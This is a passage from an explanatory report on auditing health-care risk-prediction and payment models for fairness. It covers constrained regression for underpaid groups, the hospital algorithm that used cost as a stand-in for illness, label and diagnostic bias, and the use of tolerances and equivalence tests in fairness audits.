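CMS's *CY 2024 Rate Announcement* (2023) and *CY 2025 Rate Announcement* both include tables of predictive ratios for this formula. Some commenters complained that they couldn't judge the accuracy of the proposed replacement without such figures, overall and for specific groups. CMS replied that the two formulas had similar predictive ratios and R-squared. Ratios for groups without their own amount in the formula are more revealing than ratios for age-sex cells, which would be a weak test of either formula on the data used to fit it.

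### Paying fairly for people with mental illness

Zink and Rose studied people with mental health and substance use disorders. They predicted 2016 costs for 100,000 privately insured US adults in MarketScan from age, sex and 62 of Medicare's condition categories, recorded in 2015. Of these adults, 13.8% had a diagnosis of a mental health or substance use disorder, but the condition categories would have identified only 2.6% of the sample as having one. Those with a diagnosis cost an average of $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else.

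Ordinary least squares underpredicted the group's costs by $1,872 per person. The regression included sex, so an audit by sex on the fitting data would have shown no average error for either sex.

Adding an indicator for the group would close the gap, but it could also reward plans for recording more of these diagnoses. Zink and Rose instead changed what the regression minimises. They compared five ways to do this, including two new ones, the covariance limit and the net compensation penalty. The table shows the fairest version of each, tested on people whose data the regression had not used.

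| Method | What it adds to least squares | R² | Predictive ratio, group | Net compensation, group | Net compensation, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | Nothing | 12.9% | 0.837 | −$1,872 | +$293 |
| Mean residual difference | A penalty on the squared gap between the two groups' average errors | 12.8% | 0.895 | −$1,208 | +$188 |
| Weighted average | A rule that removes 80% of the shortfall | 12.6% | 0.964 | −$411 | +$62 |
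| Net compensation | A penalty proportional to the shortfall | 12.5% | 0.980 | −$232 | +$34 |
| Covariance | A limit on the covariance between group membership and error | 12.4% | 0.996 | −$46 | +$4 |
| Average | A rule that removes the whole shortfall | 12.4% | 0.996 | −$46 | +$4 |

The last two methods removed 98% of the shortfall and lowered R-squared by half a percentage point. The remaining $46 appears because the rule holds exactly only for the people used in fitting, not for new data. If a government cares about access to mental health care, the improvement looks well worth the lower R-squared.

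The net compensation penalty keeps falling as payments for the group rise, even after the shortfall is gone, so a heavy penalty produces a large overpayment. At three times the best setting, R-squared dropped to 9%. But this method performed well in simulations where the regression had the wrong form, while the covariance and average rules often performed poorly.

Zink and Rose set the covariance limit at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the original covariance and got the same result each time, although a limit of 80% should have left most of the shortfall in place. A likely explanation is that the constraint, as printed, compares a sum over all enrollees with a limit calculated as an average. Every limit would then be practically zero, which would also explain why the results match those of the average rule.

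Zink and Rose applied Medicare's condition categories to people with private insurance, so their figures don't measure what a marketplace plan actually loses on these patients. The figures also provide little information about individuals within the group. The new formula has no indicator for the group, so it raises payments for conditions that group members tend to have, nearly tripling the amount for schizophrenia. A plan may receive little or no extra money for someone whose depression falls outside the recognised categories.

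### Fixing one group can unbalance others

A fairness rule also undoes the guarantee for age and sex. Suppose that the rule removes a group's whole shortfall and that total payments stay the same. Minimising squared error under those two conditions gives, for each age-sex cell in the fitting data:

net compensation = μ × (group's share of the cell − group's share of everyone)

Here μ is the original gap between the two groups' average errors, divided by the share of the variation in group membership that the formula's variables can explain. The less these variables explain, the more the formula has to distort other payments to get money to the group.

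In Zink and Rose's data, the gap was $2,165. If the formula's variables explained a fifth of the variation in who belonged to the group, μ would be about $10,800. Zink and Rose don't report results by sex, but suppose that 16% of women and 11.4% of men were in the group, which are invented shares that fit the overall 13.8%. The new formula would then overpay by about $240 per woman and underpay by about $260 per man. A formula that passed an audit by sex perfectly could therefore fail the same audit after a correction for mental illness.

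Withagen-Koster and colleagues measured this kind of side effect in the Dutch study. They couldn't put self-rated health into the formula, because the survey covered about 380,000 people and the formula has to cover 17 million. Instead, they used it as a constraint, requiring the formula to remove 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the average errors for people in good and in poor health. R-squared fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, from 27.9% to 27.6%.

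The full constraint reduced shortfalls for some groups. The shortfall fell from €811 to €184 for people who had ever had a stroke, and from €433 to €24 for people who had ever had cancer. For people with diabetes, a shortfall of €192 became an overpayment of €538. Payments became less accurate for groups that the formula had already paid for correctly. For people who had received home care in the previous year, the average error went from zero to an overpayment of €1,158.

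The table groups people by self-rated health and by whether the formula's data showed any sign of illness. The first and last columns of figures are from Withagen-Koster and colleagues. The middle column is interpolated between them, because the amounts change linearly with the constraint.

| Self-rated health | Sign of illness in the formula? | Net compensation, no constraint | 40% constraint | 100% constraint |
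|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or worse | Yes | −€455 | −€131 | +€356 |
| Fair or worse | No | −€564 | −€582 | −€608 |
| Good or very good | Yes | +€479 | +€608 | +€802 |
| Good or very good | No | +€72 | −€40 | −€209 |

Under the constraint, the average payment for everyone in poor health matched their average cost, but the errors within that group grew. People who felt ill but had no illness recorded in the formula already had the largest shortfall, and the constraint increased it. The formula could not distinguish them from healthy people, so it lowered payments for both groups. People who felt well despite a recorded illness became even more profitable.

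Withagen-Koster and colleagues compared the versions by summing the absolute value of each group's total error. The 40% constraint did best, with a sum 19% below that of ordinary least squares, while the 80% and 100% constraints did worse than no constraint. When they gave more weight to expensive groups and to underpayment, the 60% constraint did best. A partial correction therefore seems safer than a complete one, but how large it should be depends on whose losses concern a regulator most.

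### Medicare payments by race and ethnicity

Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, question the standard used so far, that a fair payment matches what a group costs. They used 2018 records to predict 2019 spending for about 4.4 million people aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare who were not also on Medicaid.

The baseline closely follows Medicare's own method. It assigns amounts to 12 age-sex cells, 86 condition categories, six combinations of conditions, the person's county, and whether the person first joined Medicare because of a disability. No condition can have a negative amount. The baseline's R-squared was 12.7%, and its MAE was $8,359, slightly more than the average cost of $8,345. Predicting zero for everyone would give an MAE equal to the average cost, so a formula very like the one used to pay Medicare Advantage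 plans does no better than that by NMAE.

The formula doesn't include race, so its errors don't have to cancel out within any racial group. The predictive ratios below are calculated from the published averages.

| Group | Mean actual spending | Net compensation, baseline | Predictive ratio, baseline | Extra payment to reach target | Net compensation at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | 0.95 | $300 | −$148 |
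| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | +$1,513 | 1.26 | $604 | +$2,117 |
| Black | $7,734 | +$691 | 1.09 | $518 | +$1,209 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | +$1,088 | 1.17 | $513 | +$1,601 |
| Non-Hispanic White | $8,557 | −$129 | 0.98 | None | Below baseline |

The formula would appear to favour Asian, Black and Hispanic people in an ordinary signed audit. Reitsma and colleagues argue that it still pays too little for them. In their view, these groups probably spend less because they have more trouble getting care, so a formula fitted to past spending underestimates their need.

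To estimate what the groups would have spent with equal access, Reitsma and colleagues fitted a separate regression to White beneficiaries only, using age, sex, county, original disability and the number of diagnosed conditions. They then applied it to the other groups. The average prediction for each group was higher than its actual average spending. For Black beneficiaries, for example, the difference was $518. The fair spending target adds this difference to what the baseline formula already pays. They also tried a simpler target that added 5% of average spending, or $417, for each person in the four minority groups. The 5% comes from the bonus Medicare pays highly rated plans.

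The study tested two ways of reaching the targets. Post-processing keeps the existing formula and adds a fixed sum to the payment for each member of a minority group and subtracts a fixed sum for each White member. The published figures imply a subtraction of about $68 a year under the first target. Constrained regression re-estimates the whole formula so that each group's average payment meets its target and the total stays the same. It shifts money between groups by changing the amounts paid for health conditions, with more paid for conditions that are more common in the minority groups.

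Both methods reduced accuracy only slightly, lowering R-squared by less than 0.1 percentage points and raising MAE by at most $21. Reitsma and colleagues see an advantage in constrained regression because it generally directed more money than post-processing to people of any race in counties with greater social and economic disadvantage. It also doesn't require a plan's payment to depend directly on a member's recorded race, which is useful because Medicare's race data are partly estimated by an algorithm. But the Dutch results are a reason for caution, because payments based on diagnoses can miss people with undiagnosed illnesses. Reitsma and colleagues also don't report errors by state of health within each racial group.

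### Past spending or needed spending

Adding race to the formula would be the simplest remedy for unequal errors by race. Under least squares, this would make every racial group's average error zero by cutting average payments for Black members by $691 and for Asian members by $1,513. Stanford HAI warns that adding indicators for marginalised groups can reinforce the inequities in the data. That can happen here because zero average error means matching payments to what each group spent, whatever the reason. A hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness had a similar flaw.

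There are still good reasons for payment formulas to match past spending. Doing so removes insurers' average profit or loss on a group, which is the main purpose of risk adjustment. Anyone can check the match against recorded bills. US law also requires Medicare's adjustments to ensure "actuarial equivalence", which CMS interprets as accurately predicting how average costs vary.

Setting a target based on need takes more judgement. For theirs, Reitsma and colleagues treat spending on White people as the right amount, although some of it may be wasteful. They also assume that people with the same number of diagnoses are equally ill. If doctors miss more illness in minority groups, as they think likely, the true gap is larger than their estimate. They present their targets as a way to test the algorithms and leave the choice of real targets to wider consultation.

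Paying plans more doesn't oblige them to provide more care. A higher payment for a group makes its members more attractive to enrol, and competition for them might improve services, but a plan could also keep the extra money. The study doesn't model how insurers would respond, and Reitsma and colleagues want any reform to ensure that the money goes towards reducing disparities.

Some economists would set payments according to the behaviour they encourage in health plans. Glazer and McGuire, whose work Withagen-Koster and colleagues build on, argued that it can be better to overpay for people the formula classifies as high-risk and underpay for those it classifies as low-risk, if this stops plans from skimping on the services that sick people use. On that view, even a predictive ratio of 1 in every group could be the wrong goal. The Netherlands has used constrained regression in its actual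 payment formula to secure fair payment for people with several chronic illnesses.

Past spending can be a poor guide for reasons unrelated to race. CMS's proposed update for 2027 used data from 2024, when Medicare was spending heavily on skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds. The update would have raised the factors for skin conditions by about 43%. When CMS reran the regression with the prices of these products cut by 90%, in line with a policy it had already adopted for 2026, the increase was 9.5%.

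## The care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Payment formulas predict spending because health plans have to cover it. Many US hospitals use the same kind of prediction to choose which patients get extra help, but they can pick the wrong people even when the cost predictions are accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented the best-known case. The commercial algorithm in that study predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

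### The score and the hospital

Care-management programmes give patients with complex needs a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals rank patients by a risk score. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

This algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues don't name the product, but they note that it was included in a 2016 comparison by Hileman and Steele, who evaluated each model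 by how well it predicted cost.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, about 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare. The researchers had the patients' medical records and bills, so they could compare each patient's score with that patient's health and later costs.

| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
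|---|---|---|
| Actual cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. For example, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher.

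To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically enrolled group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect to achieve the 46.5% that people usually quote, because the simulation uses conditions recorded in the year being predicted, and a hospital has to choose patients for the programme before those records exist.

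### Why an audit of cost error would have passed it

The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients, or $1,144 less when the comparison held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination, lower trust in doctors, and difficulty keeping appointments because of transport, jobs and childcare.

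Suppose a hospital spends $5,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $4,000 on patients in group B, and a model predicts everyone's cost perfectly. The programme enrols anyone whose predicted cost is at least $20,000.

| Patient | Conditions | Actual cost | Predicted cost | Error | Enrolled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Group A | 5 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 | Yes |
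| Group B | 4 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 | No |
| Group B | 5 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | Yes |

This model is perfect on every measure of cost error, with a mean absolute error of zero in both groups, predictive ratios of 1, and an R-squared of 1. Yet a patient in group B needs five conditions to get a place, while a patient in group A needs four. A predicted cost of p corresponds to p/s conditions in a group whose spending per condition is s. A patient in group B therefore has 5,000/4,000 = 1.25 times as many conditions as a patient in group A with the same score. This 25% difference is close to the 26.3% in the hospital data.

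The problem is the label, the outcome the developers trained the cost model to predict. Making the model more accurate can't help, because its errors are already zero.

The real algorithm's cost errors would have looked harmless. If the score predicted cost correctly on average for White patients, the figures in the first table imply predictive ratios for Black patients of about 0.97 at the median score and 0.96 in the top 5%. Both are well within the 0.90 to 1.10 range that CMS treats as accurate.

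Simpler checks would also have missed the problem. Black patients cost more than White patients on average ($8,442 against $7,540), so comparing total spending would not have shown that they were getting less care for their level of illness. They had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients. They also made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the automatically enrolled group, so someone comparing only those shares could have concluded that the algorithm favored them.

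Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this. The previous year's costs and procedures already reflect how much care a person tends to get, so the algorithm could predict low spending for someone without any information about why it was low. Adding race would have changed little, because costs at a given score were already nearly equal across races.

Race can be a useful predictor when the label measures illness more directly than cost does. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained models to estimate diabetes risk from a national survey that includes laboratory tests. The model without race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. Including race and ethnicity corrected these errors.

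### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in their labels. They used two-thirds of the data for training and tested the models on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
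|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, to 26.7%. The group selected by the health model accounted for less of the hospital's total spending but almost the same share of avoidable costs, so a hospital that runs the programme to prevent emergencies would lose very little by switching. The 26.7% figure is a better guide than 46.5% to what a working model could achieve, because it comes from predictions made with the previous year's data.

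Doctors corrected only a little of the imbalance. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If the same number of patients had been chosen by predicted chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

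Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) got some of the benefit of changing the label by removing predictors instead. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, they trained two cost-prediction models on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One used all 150 available predictors, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

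This goes against the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the advice holds when the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, but can fail when the difference is systematic. If, with the other inputs held fixed, an input is associated with a higher label but a lower true outcome, a linear model predicts the true outcome better without it. Past spending may partly fit this pattern. Between two people with the same recorded illnesses, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but may simply have better access to care. An auditor who compared the two models by cost error would normally prefer the larger one, even though it was worse at finding sick patients.

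### An audit that learns its own groups

Obermeyer and colleagues compared groups they had chosen in advance. In a re-audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) also look for groups that nobody has named beforehand. They sort patients into "pockets" of people who are similar in the ways that matter for predicting illness, then measure the average error in each pocket.

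They also used the released synthetic data, which has 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them for Black patients. A computer generated these records to imitate the statistical patterns of the originals, so the results may not hold exactly for the hospital's real patients. The records also don't link different years for the same person.

The outcome was the number of active chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35. To form the pockets, Modenesi and colleagues trained a random forest of 200 decision trees to predict this number from 148 features of the previous year's data, such as conditions, costs, laboratory tests, drugs and age bands. Each tree sorts patients into end points called leaves, and two patients count as similar if they land in the same leaf in many of the trees. A feature that doesn't help to predict illness rarely affects where a patient lands, so it has little effect on who counts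 as similar.

The method then links each patient to about 30 of the most similar others, keeps only the links that run both ways, and looks for clusters in the resulting network. In this data it found five, without using race or sex to form them. The researchers defined the pockets using one part of the data and measured errors on another, so the outcomes that shaped a pocket could not also inflate its measured error. A second, simpler set of pockets groups patients by the features with the most weight in a linear regression, which catches errors that follow a single strong predictor.

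A cost score doesn't measure illness directly, so Modenesi and colleagues fitted a curve that converts each commercial score into an expected number of conditions. The converted score was accurate on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed, but it was wrong in all five forest pockets. The sickest pocket made up a third of patient-years, and most people in it had high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. The score predicted 0.78 conditions too few for this pocket and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the other four. The simpler set of pockets isolated the 3% with the most previous conditions and kidney disease, for whom the score predicted 4.3 conditions, compared with 7.7 observed.

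The overall agreement is weak evidence that the score ranked people accurately by illness. The curve came from isotonic regression, a least-squares fit that requires only that a higher score never predicts fewer conditions. Like the payment formulas, this fit makes the average prediction equal the average outcome in the data used for fitting. The overall error in a similar sample would therefore almost certainly be near zero even if the score ranked people badly.

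The errors in the pockets show that the cost score misses a lot of illness that was visible in the previous year's data, which matters for a programme meant for the sickest patients. By themselves, they don't show that the score puts one group of people at a disadvantage, because any score that contains less information about illness than the 148 features will predict too little for the sickest people and too much for the healthiest. Even predicting 1.35 conditions for everyone would give the same pattern.

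Modenesi and colleagues compared Black and White patients. The score underpredicted the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. This is partly because the score was too low for both groups in the sickest pocket, which held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White patient-years. Based on the published figures, this difference in shares explains very roughly 0.2 of the 0.65. The rest is a gap between Black and White patients in the same pocket, which was 0.61 in the sickest one. That pocket holds a third of all patient-years, so some of the gap inside it could still be because Black patients there were sicker than the others.

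If a group's only problem is that it has more people in a badly predicted set of patients, better predictions for everyone in that set would solve it. A gap between groups within the set suggests that the same records mean different things for different people, and that the label may be the cause.

Simulations with planted errors give some reason to trust the method. When the error affected one demographic group, the combined audit located it better than the strongest alternative grouping in 15 of 17 scenarios. The audit did badly when the error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome, because the pockets are designed not to depend on such features.

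### A gap between women and men

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differ only in their label, one predicting the logarithm of cost and the other the number of chronic conditions. They converted both models' predictions to a number of conditions, using the same method as for the commercial score. In the table, a positive gap means the model overpredicts more, or underpredicts less, for the first group named. The ranges in brackets are the study's confidence intervals.

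| Prediction | Black–White gap in conditions | Female–male gap in conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial score | −0.65 (−0.82 to −0.47) | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |
| Cost-label model | About −0.60, implied by other figures | +0.73 (0.64 to 0.82) |
| Health-label model | −0.13 (−0.25 to −0.01) | None detected |

The cost-label model overpredicted the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men, a gap more than half the average number of conditions. The gap appeared in every forest pocket and ran in the opposite direction to the racial gap. In these data, women tended to be less ill than men with the same predicted cost, so a programme that used this model would pass over some men who were sicker than the women it enrolled.

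The researchers don't explain the gap. Their use of the logarithm of spending may have contributed, because it gives great weight to whether a person used any care. On the scale they used, the step from no spending to $1,000 is as large as the step from $1,000 to $1 million. If women in the data were more likely than equally ill men to see a doctor during the year, the model would give the women higher scores. The commercial score might have a much smaller gap because it predicts spending in dollars.

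An audit of cost error by sex could miss this completely, because a model can predict women's and men's costs equally well even when the same cost reflects different amounts of illness in women and men. The normalised errors for the Large Medical Model were meant to show roughly this kind of equal accuracy.

The health-label model performed well partly because the audit scored it on the outcome it was trained to predict. A different measure of health, such as blood pressure or days in hospital, would have been a harder test.

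### When cost is the right label

An insurer setting next year's budget, or pricing cover for an employer's largest claims, needs to predict cost itself. If some members get less care than they need, the insurer's bills for them will still be low, and predicting higher bills would make the budget wrong. Cost is also the right target for plan payment as long as the aim is to remove insurers' profit or loss on a group, though the fair spending targets that Reitsma and colleagues tested deliberately depart from past costs.

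Allocating care is different, because the prediction affects who gets treated. If spending on some patients is low because they have poor access to care, a cost score gives them low priority, which helps to keep spending on them low. In that situation, *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) recommends predicting another outcome, such as the number of chronic diseases. If the developer's main concern is cost, the paper suggests building fairness into the objective the model minimises, as Zink and Rose did for mental health.

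Care management falls somewhere between the two, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable. The programme is partly meant to save money, and patients with high future costs might offer the largest savings. But the evidence they cite suggests that these programmes don't lower spending overall. They work mainly by preventing the sudden declines that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would fit that purpose better than total cost.

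A hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Even a perfect measure of illness would only approximate that benefit, because some very sick people may gain little from more contact with a nurse. Estimating the benefit requires comparing outcomes for similar patients with and without the programme. Hospitals usually skip this comparison and assume that the people with the greatest needs benefit most.

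### Recorded illness depends on access too

A count of chronic conditions can also miss illness, because it comes from diagnoses, and a person has to see a doctor to get one. Chen and colleagues point out that providers record diagnosis codes for billing and sometimes have financial reasons to report too many or too few. They also note that women can have different symptoms of acute heart disease and may get treatment later as a result, which can distort the records a model learns from.

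In England, around 30% of people with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis, according to figures cited by Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*. In the UK health records they used to study chronic kidney disease, people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test in a six-month period. More testing finds more disease, so a model trained on recorded diagnoses underestimates the risk for people without diabetes, who are tested less.

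To correct for this, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues treat the true stage of the disease as hidden and infer it from occasional test results. If one group's disease tends to be more advanced when first found, doctors have probably been missing earlier cases in that group. The method uses such patterns to estimate how many people would have a diagnosis if doctors tested everyone as often as they test people with diabetes. Among people without diabetes, an ordinary model predicted only about 65% of this estimated number of diagnoses, and the corrected model predicted 99%. These figures depend on the method's assumptions about how the disease progresses, because nobody can observe the missing diagnoses directly. In simulations, where the true answer is known, the correction also removed almost all of the underprediction.

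The same problem could affect the 2026 re-audit. The forest pocket with the largest overprediction consisted of patients with no routine laboratory tests but relatively high past costs. The commercial score predicted 0.92 conditions for them, while their records showed 0.20. These patients may have been healthy and had expensive care for something temporary. Without routine tests, though, some may have had undiagnosed diabetes or kidney disease, in which case the score was more accurate than it appears. An audit against recorded conditions can't distinguish between these explanations.

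Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite having more chronic conditions, so doctors may have missed more of their illness. If they did, the true gap in health at a given score was wider than the published one. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to the proposed remedy than to the original finding. A model trained on recorded conditions would still rank some sick people too low, although in this hospital it clearly did better than a model trained on cost.

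National survey data hint at how far diagnoses and health can diverge. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) reports that Black respondents had slightly fewer diagnosed priority conditions than White respondents, an average of 1.80 against 1.97, but rated their own physical health as worse. These averages don't adjust for age. A younger group would normally have fewer conditions, but youth would not explain the worse self-rated health. Among the tenth of respondents with the highest healthcare costs, Black people had more conditions than White people and spent nearly twice as many nights in hospital.

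A model can rely less on any single record by combining several. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) responded to Obermeyer and colleagues in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, using the same synthetic data. Adjusting the cost prediction for race narrowed the gap in chronic conditions only slightly. The gap largely disappeared when they instead predicted true health, treating it as a hidden quantity that costs, chronic conditions, high blood pressure and other measures reflect imperfectly.

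The basic version of their model assumes that the errors in these measures are unrelated once we account for true health. Poor access to care breaks that assumption, because someone who rarely sees a doctor has both low costs and few diagnoses. Boeschoten and colleagues can allow a particular measure to behave differently by race, but if poor access lowers all the measures together, the data look the same as if the group were healthier. A measure that doesn't depend on seeing a doctor, such as the self-rated health in the Dutch payment study, could help to distinguish poor access from better health, but insurance claims don't include one.

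## How large a gap counts: tolerances and sample size in published audits

Even with a suitable label and error measure, an auditor will nearly always find some gap between groups. The auditor then needs a tolerance (the largest gap to accept as harmless) and enough data to tell whether the true gap is within it. For example, CMS's range of 0.90 to 1.10 for predictive ratios would let a plan lose up to 10% on a group. Other auditors have chosen very different limits, often without giving a reason, and some ignore how much the observed gap could vary by chance.

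### A limit of 0.1 on a log scale

*Ethical AI in Healthcare*, a 2024 abstract by Zhou, Gupta and colleagues for a conference of the health economics society ISPOR, describes a gradient boosting model that predicts a year of Medicare spending for older adults with newly diagnosed colorectal cancer. The data covered 32,702 patients, and the model used 86 features of the patients and their neighbourhoods. Zhou and colleagues compared R-squared, MAE and root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) between groups, and called any difference between −0.1 and +0.1 fair.

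Average spending was $66,753 and the model's RMSE was 0.65, which can't be in dollars. The researchers almost certainly predicted the logarithm of spending, as some of them did in a related study at the same conference. A limit of 0.1 would be ten cents if it were in dollars, and practically every model would fail.

On a natural log scale, a prediction that is 0.1 too low is about 10% below the actual cost, or nearly $7,000 for a patient with average spending. A gap of 0.1 in RMSE is harder to convert to dollars. Suppose that the log errors in two groups average zero and follow a bell curve, with an RMSE of 0.60 in one group and 0.70 in the other, a gap that counts as fair under the rule. If the developer converts the predictions straight back to dollars, each group's predictive ratio is e^(−RMSE²/2), which gives 0.84 and 0.78. The model then underpredicts costs for both groups, by about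 $3,500 more per patient in the second group if actual costs average $66,753 in both.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same limit of 0.1 to R-squared, where it equals a fifth of the model's overall value of 0.50. There is no reason to expect this limit to be equally strict for all three measures.

The RMSE was higher for Black, poor and male patients than for White, better-off and female patients, and the researchers concluded that the results suggested bias. The abstract doesn't give the size of these gaps or the direction of the errors.

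### What flipping an attribute can show

Zhou and colleagues also ran flip tests. A flip test changes one recorded attribute, for example from female to male, leaves the rest of the record alone and reruns the model. Flipping did not change their fairness measures, although comparing groups had suggested bias.

These results are compatible, because a flip test shows only whether the model's predictions depend on the flipped field. It does not detect the effect of other fields that differ between groups, such as past spending or neighbourhood income. The hospital algorithm that ranked Black patients too low did not use race, so it would have passed a flip test by race.

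A good model can also fail a flip test. Suppose a model adds expected maternity costs for 30-year-old women. Its prediction changes when the record is changed from female to male, but without the added maternity costs it would underpredict the women's costs.

The sister study, by Siddiqui, Mbous and colleagues, in *Machine Learning in Healthcare*, covered 902 older adults with Hodgkin's lymphoma. Flipping produced no significant differences, and the researchers concluded that neither this test nor the model's performance revealed unfairness, though they found the model less robust for disadvantaged groups. The RMSE, on a log scale, was 0.52 for non-White patients and 0.576 for White patients, a gap within a limit of 0.1. But the published confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) were 0.42 to 0.62 and 0.49 to 0.66. If the two estimates are independent,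 the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −0.17 to +0.05, so the true gap could be well over 0.1.

### Limits for a readmission model

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) tested a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, using 62,285 admissions and 16 groups defined by race, age, gender and insurance. Adisa allowed a gap of up to 0.05 in AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, and up to 0.10 in the share of readmitted patients that the model failed to flag. The largest gaps were 0.030 and 0.034, respectively, so every group passed.

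Adisa gives no reason for either limit, and both are fairly generous for this model. The model missed about 39% of readmissions overall, so the second limit would allow it to miss 39% in one group and 49% in another. Its AUC was 0.689, where 0.5 is chance, so a gap of 0.05 is about a quarter of its advantage over chance.

The paper gives a confidence interval for the overall AUC but none for the groups. The widest AUC gap was between 11,213 Medicaid admissions (0.678) and 1,737 admissions with "other" insurance (0.708). If 18% of each group returned to hospital, as in the full sample, a standard formula gives a 90% interval for the gap of roughly 0.00 to 0.06, so the gap could still be above the limit. The missed-case result is better supported, because the interval for the same two groups is about −0.02 to +0.08, which is within 0.10.

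### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

An ordinary significance test assesses how surprising the data would be if there were no gap. In a small sample, even a large gap may not be surprising. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, points out that a conventional p-value cannot provide evidence in favour of the assumption of no effect, only against it.

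The weight of a non-significant result depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. As *Replication of null results* explains, a study with 80% power misses a real effect of the assumed size 20% of the time. Medical studies often mistakenly treat a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant test for a difference.

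In a sample of millions of insurance members, a difference of a few dollars can be highly statistically significant and still be too small to matter.

An equivalence test deals with both problems by starting from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, describes the usual method. The researcher sets a tolerance δ, then runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of −δ or lower and one against a gap of +δ or higher. A researcher who can reject both can conclude that the true gap is between −δ and +δ.

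An auditor can run the same test at the 5% level more simply by computing the gap's 90% confidence interval. The gap passes exactly when that interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the interval next to the tolerance, which lets readers apply a stricter limit.

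Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that equivalence tests suit regulation because they put the burden of proof on the firm that controls the algorithm. Under an ordinary test, a firm with little data would usually pass. Huang and Hooker instead use three verdicts: a pass if the interval is entirely inside the tolerance, a fail if it is entirely outside, and "insufficient information" otherwise.

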